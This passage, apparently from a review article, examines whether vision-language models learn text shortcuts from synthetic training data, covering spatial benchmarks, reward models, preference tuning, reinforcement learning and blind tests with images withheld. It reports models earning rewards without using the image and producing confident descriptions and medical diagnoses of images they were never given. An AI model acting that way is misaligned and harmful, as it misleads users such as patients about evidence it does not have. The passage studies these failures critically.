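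That conclusion is too strong. After training on VSI-Train-10k, the same LLaVA-Video-7B gained 11.7 points on the debiased set without seeing any video, so a gain of 7.7 points could in principle come entirely from the text. Testing the model without video after training it on the simulated questions would check this more directly.

The results are mixed across question types. On the original test, the score for distances between objects rose from 15.2 to 35.2, but always giving the most common answer scores 32.0, so most of the 20-point gain could come from learning what distances are typical indoors. The gain for the order in which objects appear is more convincing. That score rose from 31.9 to 58.3, while always giving the most common answer scores only 25.2, and the gain was almost as large on the debiased set. Some objects do tend to appear at certain positions in the order, but simulated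 houses probably don't share all of these patterns with real ones.

A comparison of two training sets also gives SIMS-V some support. One set copied the mix of question types in VSI-Bench, while the other had only three types, covering distance, direction and order of appearance. The three-type set gave higher scores at every size from 1,000 to 25,000 examples. A model that learned only the usual answers to each type should do better after training on all the types. However, the three-type set may have helped because it left out simulated questions whose usual answers were wrong for real homes.

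Yang and colleagues make a similar argument for Cambrian-S, a set of models trained on VSI-590K and general video data. VSI-590K contains 590,667 questions made with templates from real scans, simulated scenes and automatically annotated images. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 67.5 on VSI-Bench and 59.9 on the debiased set. Yang and colleagues regard the second score as confirmation that the model learned more than language patterns.

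For Cambrian-S there are blind scores to check this, because Brown and colleagues tested an early version in the stress-test study:

| Model | Debiased, with video | Debiased, without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, tuned on VSI-Train-10k | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 38.4 | 25.1 | 13.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, untuned | 31.9 | 20.2 | 11.6 |

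(The last row comes from a separate evaluation, so its scores differ slightly from those given earlier.) The video adds 26 points to Cambrian-S's score, more than twice as much as it adds for the untuned LLaVA-Video-7B. This larger gain is much better evidence that training improved the use of the video than a high score on the debiased set alone would be. Cambrian-S also learned shortcuts. On the original test it scored 46.9 without the video, the highest blind score of the seven models Brown and colleagues compared.

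Yang and colleagues also point to route planning, a type of question absent from their training data. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.8 on it, compared with 28.4 for always giving the most common answer. This score cannot come from memorising answers to route-planning templates. However, the three smaller Cambrian-S models scored between 25.8 and 29.9, so only the largest showed this kind of transfer.

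The drop in score from the original test to the debiased one is a poor substitute for a blind score. With 32 video frames, SenseNova-SI fell by 5.9 points and Cambrian-S by 8.0, and Cai and colleagues infer from this that SenseNova-SI relies less on text. But LLaVA-Video-7B, which had not been tuned on VSI-Train-10k, also fell by more than 5 points, so the remaining questions are harder for reasons that may not involve a learned shortcut.

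### Losses on other benchmarks

If a model has learned only the patterns in one set of templates, its gains should disappear on spatial questions from other sources. Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond 3D VQAs* that this happens. They cite earlier experiments in which three specialised models, ViLaSR, Spatial-MLLM and VG-LLM, improved greatly on VSI-Bench after tuning but did worse on MMSI-Bench and two other spatial tests. They give no figures for these losses. Cai and colleagues report that ViLaSR scored 30.2 on MMSI-Bench, higher than the 26.8 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, so whether a loss appears may depend on how the models are tested.

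In a more detailed comparison, Cai and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B on one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on several benchmarks.

| Training data | VSI-Bench | MindCube | SITE | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 28.0 |
| VSI-590K | 64.0 | 26.7 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| GQA | 26.6 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 27.4 |
| VQA | 30.0 | 15.3 | 20.2 | 26.9 |

Training on VSI-590K raised the VSI-Bench score by 21.9 points but lowered the MindCube score below the 33.0 expected from guessing. The score on SITE, a broad collection of spatial tasks, also fell. Cai and colleagues write that the MMSI-Bench score dropped noticeably too, but it rose by one point.

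Shortcut learning may not explain these losses. In the last row, training only on VQA's human-written questions, which are unrelated to the VSI-Bench templates, lowered the MindCube and SITE scores much further. Narrow training of any kind can make a model forget other skills or answer in the wrong format. The 3-billion-parameter model tuned on MindCube scored only 1.7% on MMSI-Bench, where guessing gives 25%. Most of its answers were probably not in a usable form, because even a model with no understanding of space would score higher if it named one of the options each time.

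Yang and colleagues found that mixing in other data prevents much of the damage. Before spatial training, one of their models scored 77.0 on EgoSchema, a test that uses long first-person videos. Training only on VSI-590K lowered this to 55.2, but training on VSI-590K and a similar amount of general video data left it at 77.3. The VSI-Bench score was 69.2 with VSI-590K alone and 65.1 with the mixed data. The mixed data still contained all the template questions, and any shortcuts in them, so the loss on EgoSchema came mainly from forgetting.

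Yeh and colleagues propose leaving spatial questions out of training. They trained models to match the same physical point across video frames and to keep its depth consistent, alongside ordinary video instruction data. They report a gain of 29.0 on the counting questions of VSI-Bench without training on any questions about 3D scenes. An advantage of this design is that the model could not have learned answer frequencies from VSI-Bench-style questions. However, always giving the most common answer to the counting questions scores 62.1, so a model could gain just by giving smaller numbers, and a blind score would again be useful.

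### When the usual answer is wrong

A better way to detect reliance on usual answers is to keep the type of question the same and change which answers are common. Some of the training experiments did this by accident. Yang and colleagues trained a model separately on each source of data in VSI-590K and tested it on the real videos in VSI-Bench. After training on houses from the simulator ProcTHOR, its score on room-size questions fell from 22.2 to 3.8, while its score on every other type of question rose.

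A model that had learned to estimate room size from video should not do so badly when the rooms change. It probably learned the room sizes typical of simulated houses and gave similar answers for real rooms instead of estimating from the video. The simulated questions may also have used a different definition of room size, in which case the model could have measured real rooms correctly by that definition and still been marked wrong.

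Counting shows a similar pattern in the SIMS-V experiments, where training on 5,000 simulated counting questions with open-ended answers lowered the VSI-Bench counting score by 22.4 points. Brown, Ray and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of objects in their simulated scenes may be responsible. If typical counts also differed between the simulated and real scenes, a model that had learned to favour the counts common in simulation would lose points for that reason too.

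Yang and colleagues designed the VSI-SUPER Count test to change the usual counts. It joins several room tours into one long video and asks for the total number of some object across all the rooms, which makes large answers more common. Cambrian-S scored 73.2 on the ordinary counting questions in VSI-Bench. On ten-minute joined videos, it scored 16.0 with 128 evenly spaced frames and 0.6 with one frame per second. Yang and colleagues note that ten minutes of video fits comfortably within the model's input limit, so length alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. The task is still harder in other ways, since the model has to remember which objects it has already counted.

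They improved the result with a mechanism that splits the video at unexpected scene changes, has the model count the objects in each part, and adds up the counts. The totals then rose roughly in line with the true numbers, which they interpret as better generalisation. But longer videos contain more rooms, so a model that answered "2" for every room would also produce totals that rise with the true count.

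## Preference data and reinforcement learning

The models in the previous sections learned mainly from reference answers. Developers often add a later stage that trains on rewards, which are scores for the answers a model writes. The reward can come from a second model trained on preferences between answers, or from a program that checks the final answer. Either kind of reward can be high for an answer that doesn't use the image.

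### Reward models that barely need the picture

A multimodal reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of an image v, a question q, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. Developers take a vision-language model and replace the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. Training then lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻))

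where σ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability that the first answer is the preferred one. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Both answers come with the same image, so the image alone cannot separate them. The model has to use how well each answer fits the image or how the two texts differ, and the texts are enough if preferred answers tend to be worded differently from rejected ones.

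Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets. VLFeedback contains preferences from an AI model, RLHF-V contains preferences from people, and POVID's rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted. The models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on average on held-out pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but only 68.1% of the time on pairs from the other two datasets.

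The table shows what happened on pairs from the training dataset when Li and colleagues removed the images.

| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

The last row shows that text cues are plentiful in all three datasets, and the middle row shows that models learned these cues even when trained with the images. The cues are about as strong in RLHF-V as in VLFeedback, so human preferences did not prevent them.

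Length is one such cue, since the preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. A habit of favouring short answers would therefore help on POVID and hurt on RLHF-V. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test pairs, text-only accuracy fell only slightly, so finer cues matter more. In POVID, for example, the inserted hallucinations often describe things the question did not ask about, and a model can learn to reject any such description. A model trained on POVID fell to 47.8% accuracy on one of the other datasets, slightly below chance.

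Li and colleagues tested whether the models use these cues when they have the image by splitting each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model got the pair right. The models with images were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got right than on those it got wrong. Some of this difference would appear without any shortcut, since both kinds of model probably make mistakes on the same hard pairs, but that seems unlikely to explain all 39.5 points.

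Their correction trains a text-only model alongside the main one and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by

w = L_text / (L + L_text)

If the text-only loss is 2.0 and the main loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.8; if the losses are swapped, it is 0.2. Pairs count for more when the text-only model's loss is high relative to the main model's. A pair with the same loss under both models gets a weight of 0.5, so the correction acts mostly on pairs where the losses differ.

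Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell by 1.2 points. The correction also helped when the reward models were used to select the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. That model scored 43.4 on MM-Vet without selection, 39.9 with selection by the ordinary RLHF-V reward model, and 44.5 with selection by the corrected one.

### Style and length in synthetic pairs

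Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model's probabilities before DPO training. Differences in wording can therefore distort training in the same way.

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, measured how much the two answers in each pair differ in four synthetic preference datasets and in their own, VaPR. They used edit distance, the number of words that have to change to turn one answer into the other.

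| Dataset | Edit distance | Average difference in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 |
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |

GPT-4o wrote the rejected answers in VaPR by making small edits to correct answers from LLaVA-665K. In one pair, the answers differ only in the number of planes in the picture, which is four in the correct answer and six in the rejected one.

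Length may be a cue despite the small average differences, because the rejected answer is reportedly the longer one in 79% of VaPR pairs, a higher share than in any of the other datasets. The cue may be weak, since the rejected answer in those pairs is only about one token longer on average and the 79% seems to include ties, such as the pair about the planes. Editing may be a second cue, because every edited answer is a rejected one. The same pattern taught caption models to treat edited captions as wrong. Training a text-only model on the pairs would show how much either cue matters.

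Preference tuning on VaPR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on NaturalBench, an adversarial test of visual reasoning, from 12.7 to 14.5. Versions tuned on HA-DPO, POVID and CSR scored between 13.1 and 13.5. Other groups had released these three models, so the differences between them and the VaPR model may not come from style and length. Tuning on VaPR also reduced models' tendency to answer "yes", but Wadhawan and colleagues had balanced the "yes" and "no" answers in their data, which alone could explain the change.

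### Rewards for a correct final answer

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model writes several responses to the same question, usually with some reasoning before the answer. A program compares each final answer with the reference and assigns a reward. The most common method, GRPO, then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, A is 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. A correct response gets the same 1.73 whether the model guessed the answer from the wording of the question or read it from the picture.

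When all eight responses are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the correctness reward does not update the model. A shortcut that already works every time therefore has little further effect on training, while one that the model uses only occasionally can quickly become more common.

### Medical models trained without images

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLThinker*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-VL on two sets of medical questions. One contained 16,512 exam questions without images. The other contained 115,456 questions from PMC-VQA, a dataset of GPT-3.5-generated questions about figures in biomedical papers. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks that include images.

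| Benchmark | Untuned | Text-only training | Image-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 49.3% | 50.7% | 55.4% |
| MMMU (medical part) | 52.9% | 56.9% | 55.3% |
| MedXpert-MM | 18.9% | 24.4% | 24.1% |
| PathVQA | 65.4% | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| SLAKE | 65.7% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| VQA-RAD | 68.8% | 64.7% | 63.5% |
| Average | 53.5% | 54.9% | 53.7% |

Text-only training had the higher average across the six benchmarks, but only because of PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. On the other five, image-text training averaged 53.0% and text-only training 52.5%. Huang and colleagues attribute the image-text run's lower overall average to the quality of its data. The two runs also covered different material, and the text-only run made five passes through its data while the image-text run made one.

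Zafar, Murali and Vashist (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested how much the same three 7-billion-parameter models rely on the image. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks (PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD) and asked each question with the right image, with a blank grey one, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy with right image | Drop with blank image | Drop with random image | Answers that changed with random image |
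|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 56.5% | 13.0 points | 12.7 points | 48.2% |
| Text-only training | 56.2% | 11.5 points | 10.5 points | 50.0% |
| Image-text training | 58.8% | 12.5 points | 10.0 points | 39.8% |

*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs Community's account for general readers, summarises this as accuracy going up while grounding in the image went down. The evidence for the drop in grounding is mostly in the last column, since the drops in accuracy hardly differ between models. Zafar and colleagues conclude that 60.2% of the image-text model's answers ignored the image, because they stayed the same when the image changed. But the correct answer to "Is the liver normal?" may be the same for two different scans, and a model that reads both correctly should then give the same answer twice.

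They also counted responses that describe something in the image but give the same final answer when the image is replaced with a random one, and call these hallucinated visual reasoning. When the image-text model described a visual finding, its answer stayed the same 60.9% of the time. The rate for all its responses was 60.2%, so the measure adds little to the last column.

In the study's most striking result, the text-only model did better on PathVQA with random images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). With only 100 questions, the confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the right image to 5 points better, so the difference could be due to chance. In this sample, image-text training also beat text-only training, the reverse of the finding that prompted the study.

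### Shortcuts in the training or in the test

Text-only training could match image-text training either because the image-text data taught a shortcut or because the benchmarks cannot detect whether a model uses the image. Zafar and colleagues' scores with blank images help distinguish between these explanations.

| Accuracy with a blank image | Untuned | Text-only training | Image-text training |
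|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 29% | 30% | 48% |
| PathVQA | 48% | 52% | 48% |
| SLAKE | 53% | 46% | 45% |
| VQA-RAD | 44% | 51% | 44% |

Image-text training used questions from PMC-VQA. On that benchmark, it raised the score with blank images by 19 points but the score with the correct images by only 7. The text-only model gained 1 point with blank images, so general medical knowledge does not explain the increase. Although the sample is small, this is good evidence that GPT-3.5's questions contain a statistical shortcut and that the model learned it through reinforcement learning. Blank-image scores did not rise on the other three benchmarks, as expected if the shortcut is specific to PMC-VQA.

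On the other benchmarks, even the untuned model scored 44% to 53% when given blank images, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

Text-only training can also succeed without either kind of shortcut, by teaching a model to reason better about what it sees. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) found evidence for this with geometry problems. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same questions with the diagrams, with grey rectangles in their place, or with no images. Before this training, the model scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 9.0% with grey rectangles.

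| Training images | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested with grey rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | +23.8 points | +1.9 points |
| Grey rectangles | +12.5 points | +1.4 points |
| None | +13.7 points | +1.5 points |

Training without the diagrams produced more than half of the full gain, and for a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles in place of the diagrams produced 78% of it. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the test had no diagrams. The models had learned something useful from the text but needed the diagrams to apply it, so a model that does well after training without images may still depend on them when it answers.

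Ye and colleagues then built a task that a model cannot learn without seeing the pictures. Each picture shows labelled points on a grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. After 30 training steps with the pictures, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on more crowded pictures rose from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training with grey rectangles in place of the pictures gave essentially no improvement.

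A further version of the experiment kept the pictures but gave each training prompt a caption containing the answer. The model still answered nearly every training question correctly, but it improved by only 12.0 points on pictures without captions, compared with 32.3 points when it was trained without captions. Everything else stayed the same, so this is unusually direct evidence that a text shortcut can reduce what a model learns from images. However, a caption containing the answer is a much stronger shortcut than those in most datasets.

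Longer training can also make a model worse at reading images it could read before. In two runs, Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps on geometry problems with their diagrams. Its geometry score rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at finding a named point and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The larger model improved slightly at that task after a shorter run, so training does not always cause this loss.

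### Rewards for using the image

*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning should penalise a model for bypassing the image, citing a model that kept nearly 94% of its performance with the images removed. But such percentages include lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues found that an untuned model kept 83% of its score on BLINK, a visual benchmark, without the images, but only 27% after they subtracted the score expected from guessing.

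Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, require the model to describe the image before it reasons and answers. The language model then tries to answer the question from the description alone, and if it succeeds, the description earns a small extra reward:

R = r_answer + r_format + 0.1·r_caption

Training a 3-billion-parameter model this way on 272,600 questions raised its MathVista score from 61.5 to 69.4, while ordinary GRPO reached only 61.8. In a smaller experiment on chart questions only, GRPO scored 59.0. Adding the description raised the score to 62.6, and adding the caption reward raised it to 64.6. The gain also depended on gradually relaxing a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With a fixed penalty, the full method scored 60.9.

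Xia and colleagues say that ordinary GRPO teaches models to ignore the image. They point to short, uninformative reasoning on easy questions and failures on harder ones, but short reasoning doesn't show that a model ignored the image, since a model can read a chart correctly and write very little about it. The caption reward doesn't guarantee that a model uses the image, because one that guesses a banana is yellow can write "a yellow banana" and still earn the reward.

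Other methods measure dependence on the image directly. *VisualFLIP* (2026) masks the part of the image that matters for the answer and gives the model a bonus based on how much its word probabilities change. The bonus is too small for a wrong answer to outrank a right one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method did better than rewarding accuracy alone on both of the paper's measures in three of four categories. Someone first has to mark the relevant region, which is easier when the question is about a street sign than when it is about the scene in general.

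*MMRPT* (2025) instead changes the questions by masking caption words that a text-only language model labels as impossible to infer from the rest of the caption. For medical models, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) proposes contrastive training with hard negatives.

*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a dependence reward at test time, without reference answers. The reward depends on the lowest of three scores: how much the likelihood of a response changes when the image is masked, how much it changes when the question is masked, and how confident the model is in the response. A detailed description unrelated to the question therefore earns little. A confident misreading of the image could still earn a high reward, because it depends on the image as much as a correct reading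 does.

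## Tests of finished models with the image withheld

Anyone can test a finished model by withholding the image and counting its correct answers. These blind scores are often high on older benchmarks and very low on some newer ones. Shortcuts learned from synthetic data are only one possible reason for a high score. The cause is harder to identify than in a training experiment, where researchers know what the model learned from. Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their training data, and the data of open models is often too mixed to trace one behavior to its source.

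### Questions that models can answer from the text

MMStar (2024), a benchmark built in response to high blind scores, excludes questions that models could answer without the image. The Test-set Stress-Test showed that this filter missed some patterns that a model can learn.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 widely used benchmarks with 23,250 questions in total. Five lightweight models from different developers, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, received only the text of each question. Each model answered every question eight times, and a question's blind score is the average over all 40 answers. The average blind score was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU.

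Repeated sampling reduces the role of luck. A model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the text was enough. Forty such guesses would almost never include more than 20 correct ones. Yuan and colleagues removed a question if more than half of its answers were right, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. Some text-answerable questions can still pass the filter because it averages across models. If two of the five models always answer a question correctly and the other three never do, the question scores 40% and is kept.

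Two further filters removed questions with faulty answers and questions that nearly every model could answer with the image. On the 7,262 questions that remained, 27 models scored 20.3% lower on average, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Text-answerable questions may therefore inflate most models' scores by similar amounts, which matters more for judging what a model can do than for choosing between models.

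The MMMU result probably owes more to knowledge than to patterns in the dataset, since the stress test found few patterns to learn there.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer questions about a missing image as if they had seen it. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including questions like "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to the models with no image attached. They counted a response as a "mirage" if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

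On average, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages, or descriptions of images they had not been given, more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

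Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, pathology image and photograph of a mole, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease together outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and the common ones included heart attack and melanoma. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushed the model towards giving one. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could still receive a diagnosis in the same way.

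Mirages may arise partly because models tend to answer even when they lack evidence. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested models on photographs that did not contain enough evidence for the question. Eight open models declined to answer only 11.4% of the time when asked the question directly. When asked whether the question was answerable, they correctly classified 78.0% of these cases as unanswerable, though they also rejected 22.8% of the answerable questions. The models therefore often answered questions that they could identify as unanswerable, so a mirage is weak evidence that a model ignores images when it is given them.

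### Blind scores compared with ordinary scores

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with images and called the result the mirage score. It averaged 70% to 80% per model and 60% to 99% per benchmark, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Guessing raises this ratio. Their version of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, contains only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. The table shows the ratio for two benchmarks on which they give full counts of blind answers. The last column subtracts the score expected from guessing (20% for MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro) from both accuracies before dividing.

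| Benchmark and model | With images | Blind | Ratio | Ratio above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

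The corrected ratios are lower but still substantial, even though MMMU-Pro was already filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve. Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy the images added. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, where the images added 39.9 points to a blind score of 37.9. It is also false for the same model on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark.

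### Knowledge, dataset patterns or prompting

A high blind score can come from general knowledge, patterns in a particular dataset or memorised test questions. Many medical questions describe the patient, and a doctor could often make a reasonable guess from that description alone. Asadi and colleagues argue that something more specific to the benchmarks also raises these scores.

Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the dataset. Asadi and colleagues attribute this to patterns that models learned from the public training questions, and to test questions that leaked into their training data. But the name also indicates that the question is from a test, which could make the model more likely to commit to an answer. Naming a different benchmark in the prompt would help separate these explanations. The prompts in the main experiment also named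 the datasets, so the blind scores above already include any such boost.

They also asked GPT-5.1 the same questions without images using two different prompts. The first did not mention that the image was missing, while the second said so and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried, and in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. They infer that a model that acts as if it has an image can use hidden patterns that it does not use when deliberately guessing. This is possible, but the second prompt also asked for a written reason and contradicted an earlier instruction to use the image. The experiment does establish that the wording of the prompt changes the blind score, although the model's knowledge stays the same.

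The strongest evidence for dataset patterns comes from a model the researchers trained. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out test questions, it outscored every large commercial model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

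This shows that ReXVQA's text contains regularities that a small model can learn. The result supports the first claim against synthetic data if machine-written text caused the regularities, but Asadi and colleagues do not identify the cues. They name biases from data-generating language models as one possible source, and real disease statistics could be another. The comparison also favours the tuned model, which was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, unlike the radiologists and the commercial models. The result does not show that models with access to the X-rays use these cues.

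### Removing every question that a model answered blind

Asadi and colleagues propose making existing benchmarks fairer with B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions on three benchmarks.

Much of that could be luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

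1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. With four options the figure is 57.8%. The actual removal rates were 74.3% on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options, and 75.3% on MMMU-Pro, which has four. B-Clean's removal rates therefore greatly overstate the share of questions that the text can answer. Averaging 40 answers, as Yuan and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

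The remaining questions are also an unusual sample. On the 240 left from MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% on the full benchmark and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The model had answered these questions wrong without the images, so it may have relied on the text again and repeated its wrong answers. But the questions may just be hard to answer from the images. Comparing the model's wrong answers with and without the images would help to distinguish these explanations.

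### Which evidence a single question needs

A correct blind answer shows that the text was enough for that model. The image might have been enough too. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, distinguish these cases with a method called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that image V and text T provide about the answer Y into four parts:

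I(V; Y) = R + U_v
I(T; Y) = R + U_t
I(V, T; Y) = R + U_v + U_t + S

R is redundant information, which is available from either the image or the text. U_v is available only from the image and U_t only from the text. S is synergistic information, which requires both. A blind model can use R and U_t. Once the text is known, the image can reduce uncertainty about Y by I(Y;V|T) = U_v + S. A blind model can therefore score high even when the image is informative, since much of the information may be redundant.

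To label real questions, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 from each of three benchmarks (ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench). Five people answered each question from the image and options, and five others from the question text and options. If most people in a group were right, the researchers counted the image or question text that group had seen as sufficient.

One ScienceQA question asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted. Either the map or the question is enough to choose Cheyenne. A SEED-Bench question asks which object has a green blanket on its back and offers a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. Anyone who knows what the words mean can choose the horse. Neither answer requires a pattern learned from a training set, and both would raise a model's blind score.

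Their automatic method, SRCoD, combines estimates of the four kinds of information with the answers 14 models gave with both sources, with each source alone, and with only the answer options. SRCoD fits a statistical model that separates each model's ability from what each question requires. It matched the human label for 61.3% of questions, compared with 25.0% for random labels and 41.5% for labels taken directly from the models' successes and failures in the four conditions.

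Raw blind results therefore don't reliably show what a person would need to answer a particular question. The human labels are also uncertain, because people know different things and agreed only moderately in the restricted conditions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by the models can distort the diagnosis. For example, if few models can read molecular diagrams, a question about one may seem to depend more on combining image and text than it does.

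### Unanswerable questions that the text reveals

Some benchmarks include questions that nobody could answer from the image, to test whether a model will decline to answer. Benchmark makers often create these questions by automatically editing ordinary ones, which can leave a trace in the wording.

To look for such traces, He and Chen trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its input was the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the model had processed either the text or the image alone. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one. Chance is 50%.

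| Test set | How its makers produced unanswerable questions | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, missing option | Deleted the right option | 100.0% | 49.8% |
| MM-UPD, unsuitable options | Supplied options that do not fit the question | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated image | Paired the question with a random image | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| TUBench, tables | Blanked out cells in the table | 50.0% | 100.0% |
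| VAD-R | Had a model write them, then filtered them | 48.1% | 47.2% |

The first row is the clearest failure. Whether the right option is missing should depend on the image, but the probe could predict this without the image, perhaps because the edited questions have one fewer option. The second row is less troubling, because if a question asks for a colour and every option is a country, the mismatch is clear from the text. Such questions still do not test whether a model uses the image.

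Automatic editing does not always leave a trace that the probe can find. On UNK-VQA, whose makers altered both images and questions, the text-only AUROC was 50.9%, close to chance. The results also do not show that finished models use these traces, since He and Chen trained the probe specifically to find them. But a model tuned on such data could learn to decline to answer whenever an option is missing.

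He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R, shows that filtering can help with machine-written questions. The researchers had a language model write questions about unedited photographs, then used a text-only probe to discard those that were easiest to classify. But the final check used features from the same model as the filter, so it may miss cues that another model would find. The final probe also had only 300 questions to learn from, compared with 5,537 for the probe of MM-UPD's missing options.

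### Benchmarks with low blind scores

Recent benchmarks show that high blind scores are avoidable. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests inferences that people make at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of 25 models, 53.6% on the 522 tasks. Without the images and videos, it scored 6.6% overall, 2.4% on the image tasks and 11.7% on the video tasks. It got only four tasks right on all three blind attempts. Most of its blind successes were on questions with two possible answers, where it chose one and invented details to support it.

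The design of the tasks probably explains much of the difference from older benchmarks. People wrote the questions specifically for this test, and reviewers rejected about 85% of them. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and a judge marks an answer correct only if it meets every listed criterion. The result therefore does not show that GPT-6 Astra relies less on text than earlier models. Testing GPT-6 Astra on MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA-MM without the images would be a fairer comparison.

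In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) varied the question while keeping the image the same. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Gemini wrote one question from the image alone and the other three with the help of the original question, simpler questions about the image, or both. Six open models then answered the original and new questions with and without the images.

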